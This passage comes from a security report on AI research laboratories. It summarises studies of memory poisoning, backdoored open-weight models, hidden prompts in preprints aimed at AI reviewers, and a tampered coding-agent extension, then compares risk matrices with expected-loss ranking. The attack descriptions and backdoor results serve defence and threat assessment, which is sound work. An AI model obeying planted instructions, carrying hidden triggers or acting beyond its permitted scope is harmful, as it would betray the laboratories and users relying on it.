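| Research log | Leads an agent to write that no variant improves on design 17 | Finding a conclusion that no longer contains the number |
| Next plan | Leaves design 9 without follow-up | Running the experiments the agents skipped |
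| Training data for a model that predicts enzyme activity | Teaches the model to favour designs like 17 | Retraining the model and rechecking its suggestions |
| Manuscript | Becomes the main result | Correcting or retracting the paper |

The research log is probably the hardest to repair, because a search for "21" won't find the conclusion. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco security researcher Idan Habler describes a similar problem, which he calls trust laundering. Untrusted data mixes with trusted data in an agent's memory, and the agent later passes it on to other users and agents as ordinary context. A laboratory that records which results each conclusion depends on has a much better chance of tracing the damage.

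Checking each step separately may not detect an attack on an agent with memory. Researchers at the University of Calgary examined 2,614 simulated attacks on such agents. One of the researchers explains in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* that some attacks passed checks on individual steps and became visible only in later interactions.

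Published errors can also enter the training data of other organisations' models. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* describes experiments on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, in which the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a model stayed the same however much clean data it was trained on. A single false measurement is a much weaker threat because correct figures elsewhere can counteract it, whereas an attacker writes poisoned documents to reinforce one another.

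### Backdoored models

An attacker can also corrupt the model that plans experiments and writes the code. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or date. Ordinary tests miss it because the testers don't know the trigger.

On 6 October 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery published *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, which describes an experiment that cost less than $50 in total. The title refers to models modified so that they no longer refuse requests, a common reason for downloading altered weights from strangers. The company planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and ran it through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The model issued the attacker's command in all 50 tests with the backdoor's trigger and behaved correctly in all 50 without it. In a demonstration,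 it leaked the project's credentials.

Fifty successes out of 50 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The Codex test also covered only one trigger and one model, with no safeguards between the model and the agent program. ProjectDiscovery claims that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a backdoor. That seems too strong for a well-confined system. The theft needed an internet connection to fetch a program and send the credentials out, so a container with no network access would probably have prevented it.

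Cutting off network access wouldn't stop a backdoor from altering an analysis script. In the closest test of this, *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada modified open-weight models to insert malicious code into specific codebases and found the method simple and reliable. A version aimed at research might change only one project's scoring code, though none of these experiments tried to falsify a scientific result.

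An attacker may need to change very little of the model. Some new open-weight models store part of what they have learned in a large lookup table, and a small set of connecting parameters controls how the stored values affect the answer. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, a study by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, altered only the connecting parameters of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. These make up 32.8 million of its 176 billion parameters, or 0.019%. The team then made harmful requests from two standard test sets and counted how often the model complied:

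| Model | Trigger present? | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 1.7% | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 3.5% | 0% |
| Altered | No | 0.9% | 0% |
| Altered | Yes | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Without the trigger, the altered model looked safer than the original on HarmBench by only one request. It answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, a gap too small to alert an operator.

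This backdoor suppressed refusals but didn't steal data or falsify results. It failed on a third to a half of the requests, even though Fogel and colleagues had wrapped every request in text meant to weaken the model's refusals. They also trained a separate altered model for each test set, though the AdvBench version worked almost as well on HarmBench (45.0%). They set out to show that such a backdoor is possible, and their results don't indicate how common it is.

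A laboratory that hosts its own model and avoids downloads from strangers can still end up with a backdoored model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes an attack called Lazarus, which changes fewer than ten rarely active neurons and needs no retraining. The attacker must be able to edit the stored weights, which a compromised employee account or storage system could allow. Microsoft hasn't seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

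### Instructions hidden in papers

In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions, such as to give only a positive review, were in white or tiny text. One co-author said the practice was a defence against lazy reviewers who used AI.

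The 17 papers show that some researchers have tried this, but not that it changed any review. Still, a system like The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer could encounter such text in any outside manuscript. A literature agent could too, because software that extracts text from documents often doesn't distinguish hidden text from visible text.

The effect can outlast the reading session if the agent has a memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* gives an example from the security company Forcepoint in which an assistant stores hidden text from a web page as a fact and, a month later, recommends a fake travel company to its user. A research agent might similarly store a claim that one version of a dataset is the corrected one, then rely on that claim in an unrelated project.

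A team at New Mexico State University measured this kind of attack, which it named GhostWriter, in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres and colleagues, 2026). The attacker sends an email, a calendar invitation or other content with hidden instructions meant to make the agent save a false memory. Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory* reports that the agent stored the false memory about 98% of the time and was later influenced by it about 60% of the time. If the 60% counts only stored memories, about 59% of attempts succeeded from start to finish.

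The team also tested a defence, AM-Sentry, which screens information before the agent saves it and again before the agent uses it. *ИИ-агентов научили помнить — теперь их память можно взломать* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the strictest version cut the attack's success rate to below 12% with little loss of usefulness. That is a large improvement, but research agents read a lot, and at a success rate of 12%, an attacker with 20 independent attempts would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

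The rates could be quite different for scientific papers, because GhostWriter targeted personal assistants. Laboratory tests may also overstate how often attacks succeed. TechRadar notes that MINJA, an earlier attack on agents' memory, succeeded more than 70% of the time, but under idealised conditions.

Forcepoint suggests storing each memory with its source and a risk score, and asking a person before accepting one that contradicts an existing entry. This would work well against the fake travel company if the agent's memory already included the real one. It is harder to use in research, where a correct new finding often contradicts an old one. It would also have missed the false 21 for design 17 if the memory held no earlier measurement of that design.

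### A backdoor in a coding tool

On 29 October 2026, a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared on Open VSX, a marketplace for code editor add-ons. The extension lets programmers use Anthropic's coding agent inside their editor. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the macOS security firm Phorion found the tampered version. Cursor, whose editor uses that marketplace, said it was available to Cursor users for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 of them. Cursor also said that Anthropic hadn't made the tampered version, and that Cursor had no evidence of a problem with the official distribution.

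The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It added a key that would let the attacker log in as the user, and opened a tunnel to the attacker's server that stayed open after the editor closed. On a researcher's machine, this would have exposed several of the assets in a typical threat model:

| Asset | How the extension exposed it |
|---|---|
| Credentials | It sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like keys or passwords. An intruder who logged in could read the values |
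| Research know-how and unpublished data | An intruder could open any file the user could |
| Generated results and logs | An intruder could edit them as well as copy them |
| Compute | An intruder could use any cluster connection the user had left open |

The rows on logging in describe what an attacker could have done, but there is no public evidence that any attacker did all of it. The login worked only on machines that accepted remote connections. Cursor said the extension lacked the rights to enable remote connections on most Mac and Windows machines, and a mistake in the malicious code often made it skip that step on Macs. There were therefore probably well below 5,000 usable backdoors. A laboratory whose staff edit code directly on a Linux server would have been more exposed, since such servers usually accept remote logins.

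In 2024, RAND had rated supply-chain compromise as highly feasible for a crime syndicate, and this compromise did not require a flaw in Claude itself. An operator could have avoided it by refusing to install any release less than two days old. That rule would also delay urgent security fixes by two days, unless someone approved an exception.

A person or agent who reviews only a package's public source code can miss malicious code in the version developers install. TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads* describes a package offering a remote interface to OpenAI's Codex. The package worked as advertised, and its source code on GitHub stayed clean. But about a month after its release, an update on npm, the site from which developers installed it, began stealing login tokens. One of those tokens never expires, so a thief could keep using the victim's account.

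### What signatures can establish

Like a hash, a digital signature reveals later changes to a file. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise checking an open-weight model file's origin before testing its behaviour. Unsigned models should go into the threat model as an open risk.

Fogel and colleagues built a checker that compares a model's files with a list signed by the publisher. It accepted the original Qwen model and rejected the version they had altered. But as they acknowledge, it wouldn't detect a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it, and someone who creates a poisoned model or package can sign it too.

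A laboratory can also compare a modified model with the original. Microsoft says that normal fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while Lazarus makes large changes in a few places. Advanced AI agents can spot such changes when asked to look, but reliable detection requires the original weights. This comparison might not catch a backdoor like ProjectDiscovery's, which was added by fine-tuning, because its weight changes may look like those in any other fine-tuned model.

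Scanning without the original is harder still. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) presented research towards a practical scanner. But *The Trigger in the Haystack* (also February 2026) finds no consensus on a practical defence that works at scale, and notes that ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor for image classifiers that it says is provably undetectable. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Downloading the developer's signed version and limiting what the model can do are better protection.

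### Holding outside data in staging

The SL5 draft is stricter and requires all data from outside to go first to a staging area physically separate from internal systems. Software there screens the data for poisoned training data, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and inputs designed to cause errors. It screens code, images, audio and video as well as text.

Thiergart and colleagues describe human review in two ways. Their overview suggests that people review all outside data before it leaves staging. The detailed control requires review only of data that the software flags or can't process, and the laboratory may check all of that data or only a sample. The second version is more practical, but it relies heavily on the software, and they concede in the draft that detecting hostile content "remains an open research problem".

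For example, suppose a system takes in 10,000 documents a week, five of them poisoned. The software catches 80% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Reviewers then receive about 204 documents, only four of them poisoned. At ten minutes each, the review takes 34 hours a week, and one poisoned document still gets through. The agents also lose live web search, because every page has to wait in staging.

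The draft has a sensible provision for documents that screening misses. The laboratory records which version of the software screened each item, so it can rescreen old data when detection improves.

False data is a harder problem than hostile text. The doctored datasets that Gyevnár and colleagues planted contained no hidden instructions, so a screen for attacks on the model might miss them. To catch them, someone has to check whether the numbers are plausible and where they came from.

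### Repeating the work

Independent replication can catch a false result even when nobody knows how it arose. In the enzyme example, measuring design 17 again would have cost $400 and could have saved the $12,000 the agents spent on its variants. On those figures, repeating the measurement is worthwhile if the chance of a serious error is above one in 30.

Repeating only the best results would not, however, catch an intruder who made a good result look bad. If the intruder had instead lowered the result for design 9, the best design, from 18 milligrams to 8, it would have dropped down the list and nobody would have had a reason to test it again. Repeating all 40 measurements would cost $16,000. Repeating four at random would cost $1,600, but would have only a 10% chance of including design 9. A laboratory that worries about sabotage should probably repeat some measurements at random as well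 as checking its best results, because a rival may gain more from hiding a discovery than from faking one.

Repeating a study with the same backdoored model, hostile package or doctored dataset may reproduce the original error, as rerunning stored code may. A stronger check uses a different model and software, and collects new data where possible. This gets expensive for long projects. Repeating the four-day *Athanor* campaign, for example, would cost roughly another $11,800. If the two results disagree, the laboratory still has to find out which is wrong, and may need a third measurement or the original instrument files.

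## Ranking the threats to one laboratory by likelihood and severity

Repeating measurements, isolating clusters and separating research teams all cost money, so a laboratory has to decide which threats to deal with first. Most teams base the decision on likelihood, the probability of a harmful event in a stated period, and severity, the harm it does if it happens. Two common ways of combining these estimates can rank the same threats differently.

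### Three threats and two rankings

This example uses a fictional laboratory and invented figures. The laboratory hosts a model that it has fine-tuned on its own data, rents 64 processors, and runs research agents that design enzymes. Its security team considers three threats: hijacked compute, theft of an unpublished result, and theft of the model weights.

The team first uses a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. It scores each threat from 1 to 5 on both and multiplies the two scores.

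| Score | Probability in a year | Loss if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 2% | Below $10,000 |
| 2 | 2–10% | $10,000–$500,000 |
| 3 | 10–40% | $500,000–$2 million |
| 4 | 40–80% | $2 million–$10 million |
| 5 | Above 80% | Above $10 million |

The team then multiplies each event's probability by its loss to get the expected loss. If each event happens at most once a year, this is the average loss per year over many years.

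| Threat | Yearly probability | Loss | Matrix score | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked compute | 0.5 | $100,000 | 4 × 2 = 8 | $50,000 |
| Theft of an unpublished result | 0.05 | $5 million | 2 × 4 = 8 | $250,000 |
| Theft of the weights | 0.01 | $20 million | 1 × 5 = 5 | $200,000 |

The matrix ranks hijacked compute joint first and theft of the weights last, but hijacked compute has the lowest expected loss, a quarter of that from theft of the weights.

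The $100,000 is close to the earlier estimate for 64 processors over 72 hours. Most of that estimate came from the chance that the intruder would expose unpublished data, so the 5% for the second threat has to exclude thefts by someone who hijacks the cluster. Otherwise, the team would count the same loss twice.

### Why the matrix gives a different order

Matrix scores are only ranks, so multiplying them doesn't measure expected loss. The first threat scores 4 for likelihood and 2 for severity, and the second scores 2 and 4, so both come to 8. But the second threat is a tenth as probable and would cause 50 times the loss, so its expected loss is five times as large.

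Safety guidance in other industries has the same fault. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher of professional information, criticises an example matrix from the UK's aviation regulator for multiplying ranks, noting that 70 degrees isn't twice as hot as 35.

The best-known critique is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), which shows that a matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, a problem Cox calls range compression. In this laboratory's matrix, a score of 8 covers expected losses from $4,000 (a 40% chance of losing $10,000) to $1 million (a 10% chance of losing $10 million). According to Cox, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

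A matrix can also rate the smaller of two risks higher, as this one does with hijacked compute and theft of the weights. Cox warns that a matrix can do worse than chance when severe events are rare and frequent events are mild, a pattern that the laboratory's three threats follow.

A two-by-two matrix shows how this can happen. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, the matrix divides each at 0.5, and every threat's two values add up to 0.75. A threat with values of 0.40 and 0.35 is in the lower half on both scales, so the matrix rates it low. A threat with values of 0.65 and 0.10 is in the upper half on one scale, so it gets a medium rating. But multiplying likelihood by severity gives 0.14 for the first threat and 0.065 for the second, so the matrix ranks them in the wrong order. It does this for every such pair of low-rated and medium-rated threats, so ranking them by coin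 toss would be more accurate. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proofs, makes the same comparison with a random ranking.

Cox also argues that a laboratory can't allocate its budget from the ratings, because they leave out what each control costs and how much risk it removes. Suppose a $5,000 firewall would cut the yearly chance of a hijacking from 50% to 10%. It would save $40,000 a year on average, or $8 for every dollar spent in the first year. Stricter access rules for results might cost $100,000 a year and cut the chance of theft from 5% to 3%, saving $100,000 a year on average, or $1 per dollar. The laboratory should buy the firewall first, even though hijacked compute has the smallest expected loss, so a ranking by expected loss isn't enough to set a budget either.

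### The case for keeping a matrix

A team can fill in a matrix in an afternoon with very little data. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises the method but acknowledges that people find it simple and intuitive and like its traffic-light colours. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who examined Cox's concern using the risks of tainted blood, accept that a matrix can promote discussion and help people distinguish high risks from low ones. If an engineer scores the severity of the theft of a result at 2 and a scientist scores it at 5, they have found a disagreement they need to discuss.

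Expected losses look more exact than they are. The laboratory's 1% chance of losing its weights is a guess, and multiplying it by $20 million doesn't make it more reliable. But someone also has to guess which band a threat belongs in. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites research in which people understood words such as "likely" very differently, even when given guidance on their meaning.

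It also cites an analysis by Douglas Hubbard in which 75% of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. If most scores are 3 or 4, most products will be 9, 12 or 16, and the matrix will barely separate the threats. An article in JPT, a petroleum industry journal, calls this crowding "centering bias" and lists it among the known faults of matrices. The article discusses a review of 30 papers that recommend matrices.

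A laboratory that wants to keep the grid can fix its worst fault by making each band start at five times the level of the band below, on both scales, and adding the likelihood and severity scores instead of multiplying them. The likelihood bands could divide at 0.16%, 0.8%, 4% and 20%, and the severity bands at $50,000, $250,000, $1.25 million and $6.25 million. Hijacked compute then scores 5 + 2 = 7, theft of a result scores 4 + 4 = 8, and theft of the weights scores 3 + 5 = 8.

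The likelihood and severity scores can be added because one more point on either scale multiplies the expected loss by about five. Two threats with the same total can still differ in expected loss by a factor of up to 25, or more in the open-ended bands, but hijacked compute is no longer tied for first.

### How much the order depends on the guesses

The ranking by expected loss can change too. If the probability that someone steals a result is 1% instead of 5%, the expected loss falls from $250,000 to $50,000, the same as for hijacked compute and below the $200,000 for the weights.

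A much smaller change would swap the top two threats. They rank equally if the probability for the result is 4% instead of 5%, or if the probability for the weights is 1.25% instead of 1%. Nobody can estimate the probability of such events that precisely, so the team should treat the two as tied.

The low ranking of hijacked compute is more certain, because at a probability of 50%, each hijacking would have to cost more than $400,000 to rank above the theft of weights.

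The matrix score does not change in proportion to probability. If the probability for the result falls from 9% to 3%, the expected loss drops from $450,000 to $150,000, but the score stays at 8. If the probability falls from 2.1% to 1.9%, the score halves to 4.

### Repeated attempts and chained steps

A yearly probability has to allow for attackers who try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and there are *n* attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

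1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt independently has a probability *p* = 0.3 of success, the chance that at least one of *n* = 5 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. A repeated attack that will probably fail on any one day can therefore be likely to succeed within a year.

An attack with several necessary steps is less likely to succeed than any single step. To steal the weights, an intruder might have to obtain a login, reach the right server and get the file out. If each step has a 70% chance of success, the chance of completing all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. But an intruder who can make five full attempts has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The extra steps protect the laboratory much better if it notices the first failure and responds.

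Both formulas assume independence, meaning that the outcome of one attempt or step doesn't change the chances of the others. Suppose the 30% is the chance that the firewall has one particular hole. An attacker who tries that hole five times will get in if it exists and fail every time if it doesn't, so the overall chance stays at 30% and the formula overestimates it. For a chain of steps, as in the earlier attack tree, the formula can underestimate the chance. If one administrator's password is enough for all three steps, the chance is 70%, not 34%.

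Attempts by AI agents are especially likely to depend on one another. Agents that run on the same model share its weaknesses, so an instruction that misleads one may mislead them all. They can also share what they learn, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board before the Hugging Face attack.

### Where the probabilities come from

Experts can estimate the likelihood of attacks that nobody has recorded, but the laboratory has to check what their estimates measure. RAND's scores, for example, give the chance that one operation succeeds against an average company. To turn such a score into a yearly probability, the laboratory has to estimate how many operations it will face. Two independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, would give a 51% chance that at least one succeeds.

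Incident counts describe real events, but they rarely include the number of systems at risk. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that OWASP counted 57 security advisories for the workflow platform n8n, 22 for Claude Code and 15 for AutoGPT. These numbers don't show that n8n is the most dangerous of the three, because a widely used product attracts more researchers looking for flaws, and a careful developer may publish more advisories.

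Foundjem and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their data: raw counts give more weight to common models than to inherently more vulnerable ones. They also calculate percentages based on the incidents reported for each model or tool. These percentages help with comparisons, but a laboratory needs to know what proportion of all users at risk had an incident.

Download counts are also a poor guide to the number of victims. Help Net Security reports that in March 2026 a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a package that connects agent software to language models, was downloaded nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it was available. One organisation can account for many downloads, and some copies may never have run.

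The laboratory can learn little about rare events from its own record. If the yearly probability of a theft were 1%, the laboratory would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a theft. At 5%, the chance would still be about 60%.

Test runs let a laboratory measure its own agents under controlled conditions, but they give a rate per run. The UK AI Security Institute's 8.2% is not a yearly probability, because that also depends on the number of runs. If an agent leaves its permitted scope in 0.1% of runs and the runs are independent, a laboratory with 1,000 runs a year has a 63% chance of at least one such event.

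A test with no failures can be falsely reassuring for the same reason. If 300 independent runs all succeed, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. At that rate, a laboratory that does 1,000 runs a year would almost certainly have at least one failure each year.

Incident counts are probably this laboratory's best starting point for assessing hijacked compute, which is common enough to leave a record. Test runs are better for assessing harm by its own agents. For theft of the weights, the laboratory has to rely mainly on expert judgment.

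### What the scoring systems measure

Security teams also use ready-made scoring systems. In the table, a method counts as measuring risk only if it combines the probability of an event with the loss it would cause.

| Method | What it measures | Result | Does it give a risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAD | Damage, reach and ease of an attack | Average of five scores | No |
| CVSS | Severity of a software flaw | 0 to 10 | No |
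| OWASP's AIVSS | Severity of a flaw in a system with agents | 0 to 10 | No |
| FAIR | Frequency and size of losses | Money per year | Yes, if the inputs are sound |
| Graph-based severity model | Predicted severity of a known flaw | 0 to 1 | No |

In DREAD, an older method from Microsoft, a team scores a threat for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, often from 0 to 10, and takes the average. An attack that scores 10 for damage and 2 for everything else gets 3.6, which ranks it below a nuisance that gets 6.8 by scoring 2 for damage and 8 for everything else. Microsoft later stopped using DREAD, partly because different people gave the same threat very different scores.

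The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual way to rate software flaws. The US government's National Vulnerability Database states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The database rates only a flaw's innate characteristics, not whether attackers are currently using it or how much the affected system matters to a particular laboratory. When a supplier announces a flaw without details, the database assumes the worst and gives it a 10. CVSS also can't rate the threat from an employee who copies files with permission, because there is no software flaw to score.

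OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. Assessors give each of ten features, such as autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory, a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The formula is:

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (sum of features ÷ 10) × threat multiplier] × mitigation factor

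In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee poisons the database that a public relations agent uses as its memory. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8, and the agent's features add up to 7.5. The threat multiplier is 0.97 because someone has shown how to exploit the flaw, and the mitigation factor is 1 because there is no effective protection. The final score is 5.8 + 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or 8.9 after rounding, which moves the flaw from medium severity to high.

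The formula's threat multiplier comes closest to measuring likelihood, but it isn't a probability. It is 1 for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting and 0.5 for one with no known exploit. The mitigation factor can't go below 0.67, so even a control that blocked the attack completely would leave about two-thirds of the score. OWASP describes that minimum as provisional.

AIVSS scores also fall in a narrow range. OWASP's first six worked examples score between 8.9 and 10, and five are rated critical. OWASP tells users to treat scores within the same severity band as equal, so AIVSS gives little help in ranking those five. It is more useful for choosing a remedy. If most of a score comes from the agent's features, OWASP advises limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the software flaw.

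Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which the security specialist Jack Jones devised, estimates risk from how many attacks are attempted in a year, what share succeed, and how much each success costs, including later costs such as fines and legal claims. If the laboratory faces ten attempts to hijack its cluster each year and 5% succeed, it can expect an average of 0.5 hijackings a year, or $50,000 in annual losses if each costs $100,000. In practice, analysts usually enter ranges and simulate thousands of years to show how widely the losses could vary.

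FAIR therefore fits this laboratory's question best. But its results are only as good as the analyst's estimates, and there is very little evidence on which to base estimates for theft of the weights.

Foundjem and colleagues built their severity model as a graph with 57,812 points, which represent software flaws, affected products, discussions on GitHub, attack techniques and groups of similar attacks. A neural network passes information along the links between them, so data about one flaw affects its estimates for related ones. The network is trained to predict a weighted score based on CVSS, with 50% from the overall score, 30% from how easy the flaw is to exploit, and 20% from its impact. A flaw with scores of 7.5, 8.6 and 6.4 gets 7.61 before conversion to the model's scale. Exploitability and impact count twice, because the overall CVSS score already includes them.

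The model's rankings had a correlation of 0.63 (1 would mean the same order) with CVSS scores for 651 flaws. This is weak evidence that the model works, because Foundjem and colleagues trained it on CVSS data. The correlation of 0.58 with the recorded costs of 87 AI incidents is more informative, though the sample is small.

In a two-week trial with 16 security analysts and 412 incidents, the average time before someone acted fell from 37 to 28 minutes. The model is therefore promising for sorting alerts, but a laboratory can't use it to estimate how likely a theft is or how much the theft would cost.

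### Harms that an average hides

The three expected losses add up to $500,000 a year, but the laboratory would never lose exactly that amount in one year. If the threats are independent and each happens at most once, the laboratory loses nothing in about 47% of years and $100,000 in another 47%. In the remaining 6%, it loses at least $5 million.

Suppose the laboratory has $10 million in reserve. It could survive the theft of a result but not a $20 million loss from the theft of its weights. If the weights have a 1% chance of being stolen each year, the laboratory has about a 9.6% chance of having to close within ten years. For a loss it couldn't survive, the laboratory should set a maximum acceptable probability instead of relying on the expected loss. It could also insure against part of the loss, and might sensibly pay a premium higher than the expected loss.

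Expected loss also doesn't distinguish irreversible harm from recoverable harm. The laboratory should spend more on preventing the theft of weights or an enzyme design, which it can't undo, than on preventing a hijacking with the same expected loss, because early detection can still limit the damage from a hijacking.

The figures so far include only the laboratory's own financial losses. An agent that breaks into another organisation may cost that organisation more than it costs the laboratory, so the ranking needs a separate row for this threat, with the victim's losses included. Insurance that reimburses only the laboratory doesn't reduce the harm to anyone else.

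Including harm to the public could reverse the ranking. Suppose stolen weights had a 2% chance of leading to $2 billion of harm to other people. The expected harm would be 0.01 × 0.02 × $2 billion, or $400,000 a year, which is more than any expected loss in the original table. Both the 2% and the $2 billion are invented, and real estimates would be very uncertain, but leaving the harm out has the same effect as assuming it is zero.

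### When to rank the threats again

A ranking can go out of date quickly because the agents, their access and the known attacks all change. General lists of risks change too. In its 2026 list, OWASP moved excessive agency (giving an AI system more freedom or access than it needs) from sixth to third, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*.

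A workable rule is to review the affected threats before any change to a model or its access, within two working days of a relevant incident, and every six months in any case.

| What changes | Examples | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A new version, further training, a larger budget for each run | Repeats the test runs and updates the probabilities |
| Access | A new tool, credential, dataset or network connection | Redraws the trust boundaries and looks for new routes to each asset |
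| Incidents | An internal alert, or a compromised supplier or package | Checks for the same weakness and updates both probability and loss |

Some changes in an agent's access matter much more than others. Help Net Security reports researcher Simon Willison's warning about agents that can read private data, receive untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. One planted instruction can be enough to make an agent with all three abilities send out private data. Meta's "Rule of Two" allows an agent only two of these abilities unless a person approves its actions. A laboratory can use the same test to decide when a change in access needs a full review.

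A move between OWASP's levels of agent adoption can also trigger a review. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* (2026) lists six, from unapproved tools that staff adopt themselves to custom agents that an organisation builds. At one level, an assistant can use the organisation's data but can't run arbitrary code. Two levels higher, an agent writes code and runs it with local or cloud privileges. Moving an agent from the lower of these two levels to the higher should prompt a full review, even if the underlying model stays the same.

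For each threat, the team should record the source of its estimates and the values at which it would make a different decision. Suppose the laboratory gives web search to agents that already read unpublished results and can contact outside services. The team then raises its estimate of the yearly chance of losing a result from 5% to 9%. The score in the original matrix stays at 8, but the expected yearly loss rises from $250,000 to $450,000. If human approval of outgoing messages would bring the chance back to 5%, it would save an average of $200,000 a year. On expected loss alone, the laboratory should add the approval step if it costs less than that, including the time researchers spend waiting. If it costs more, the laboratory could withhold web search from agents that read unpublished results.
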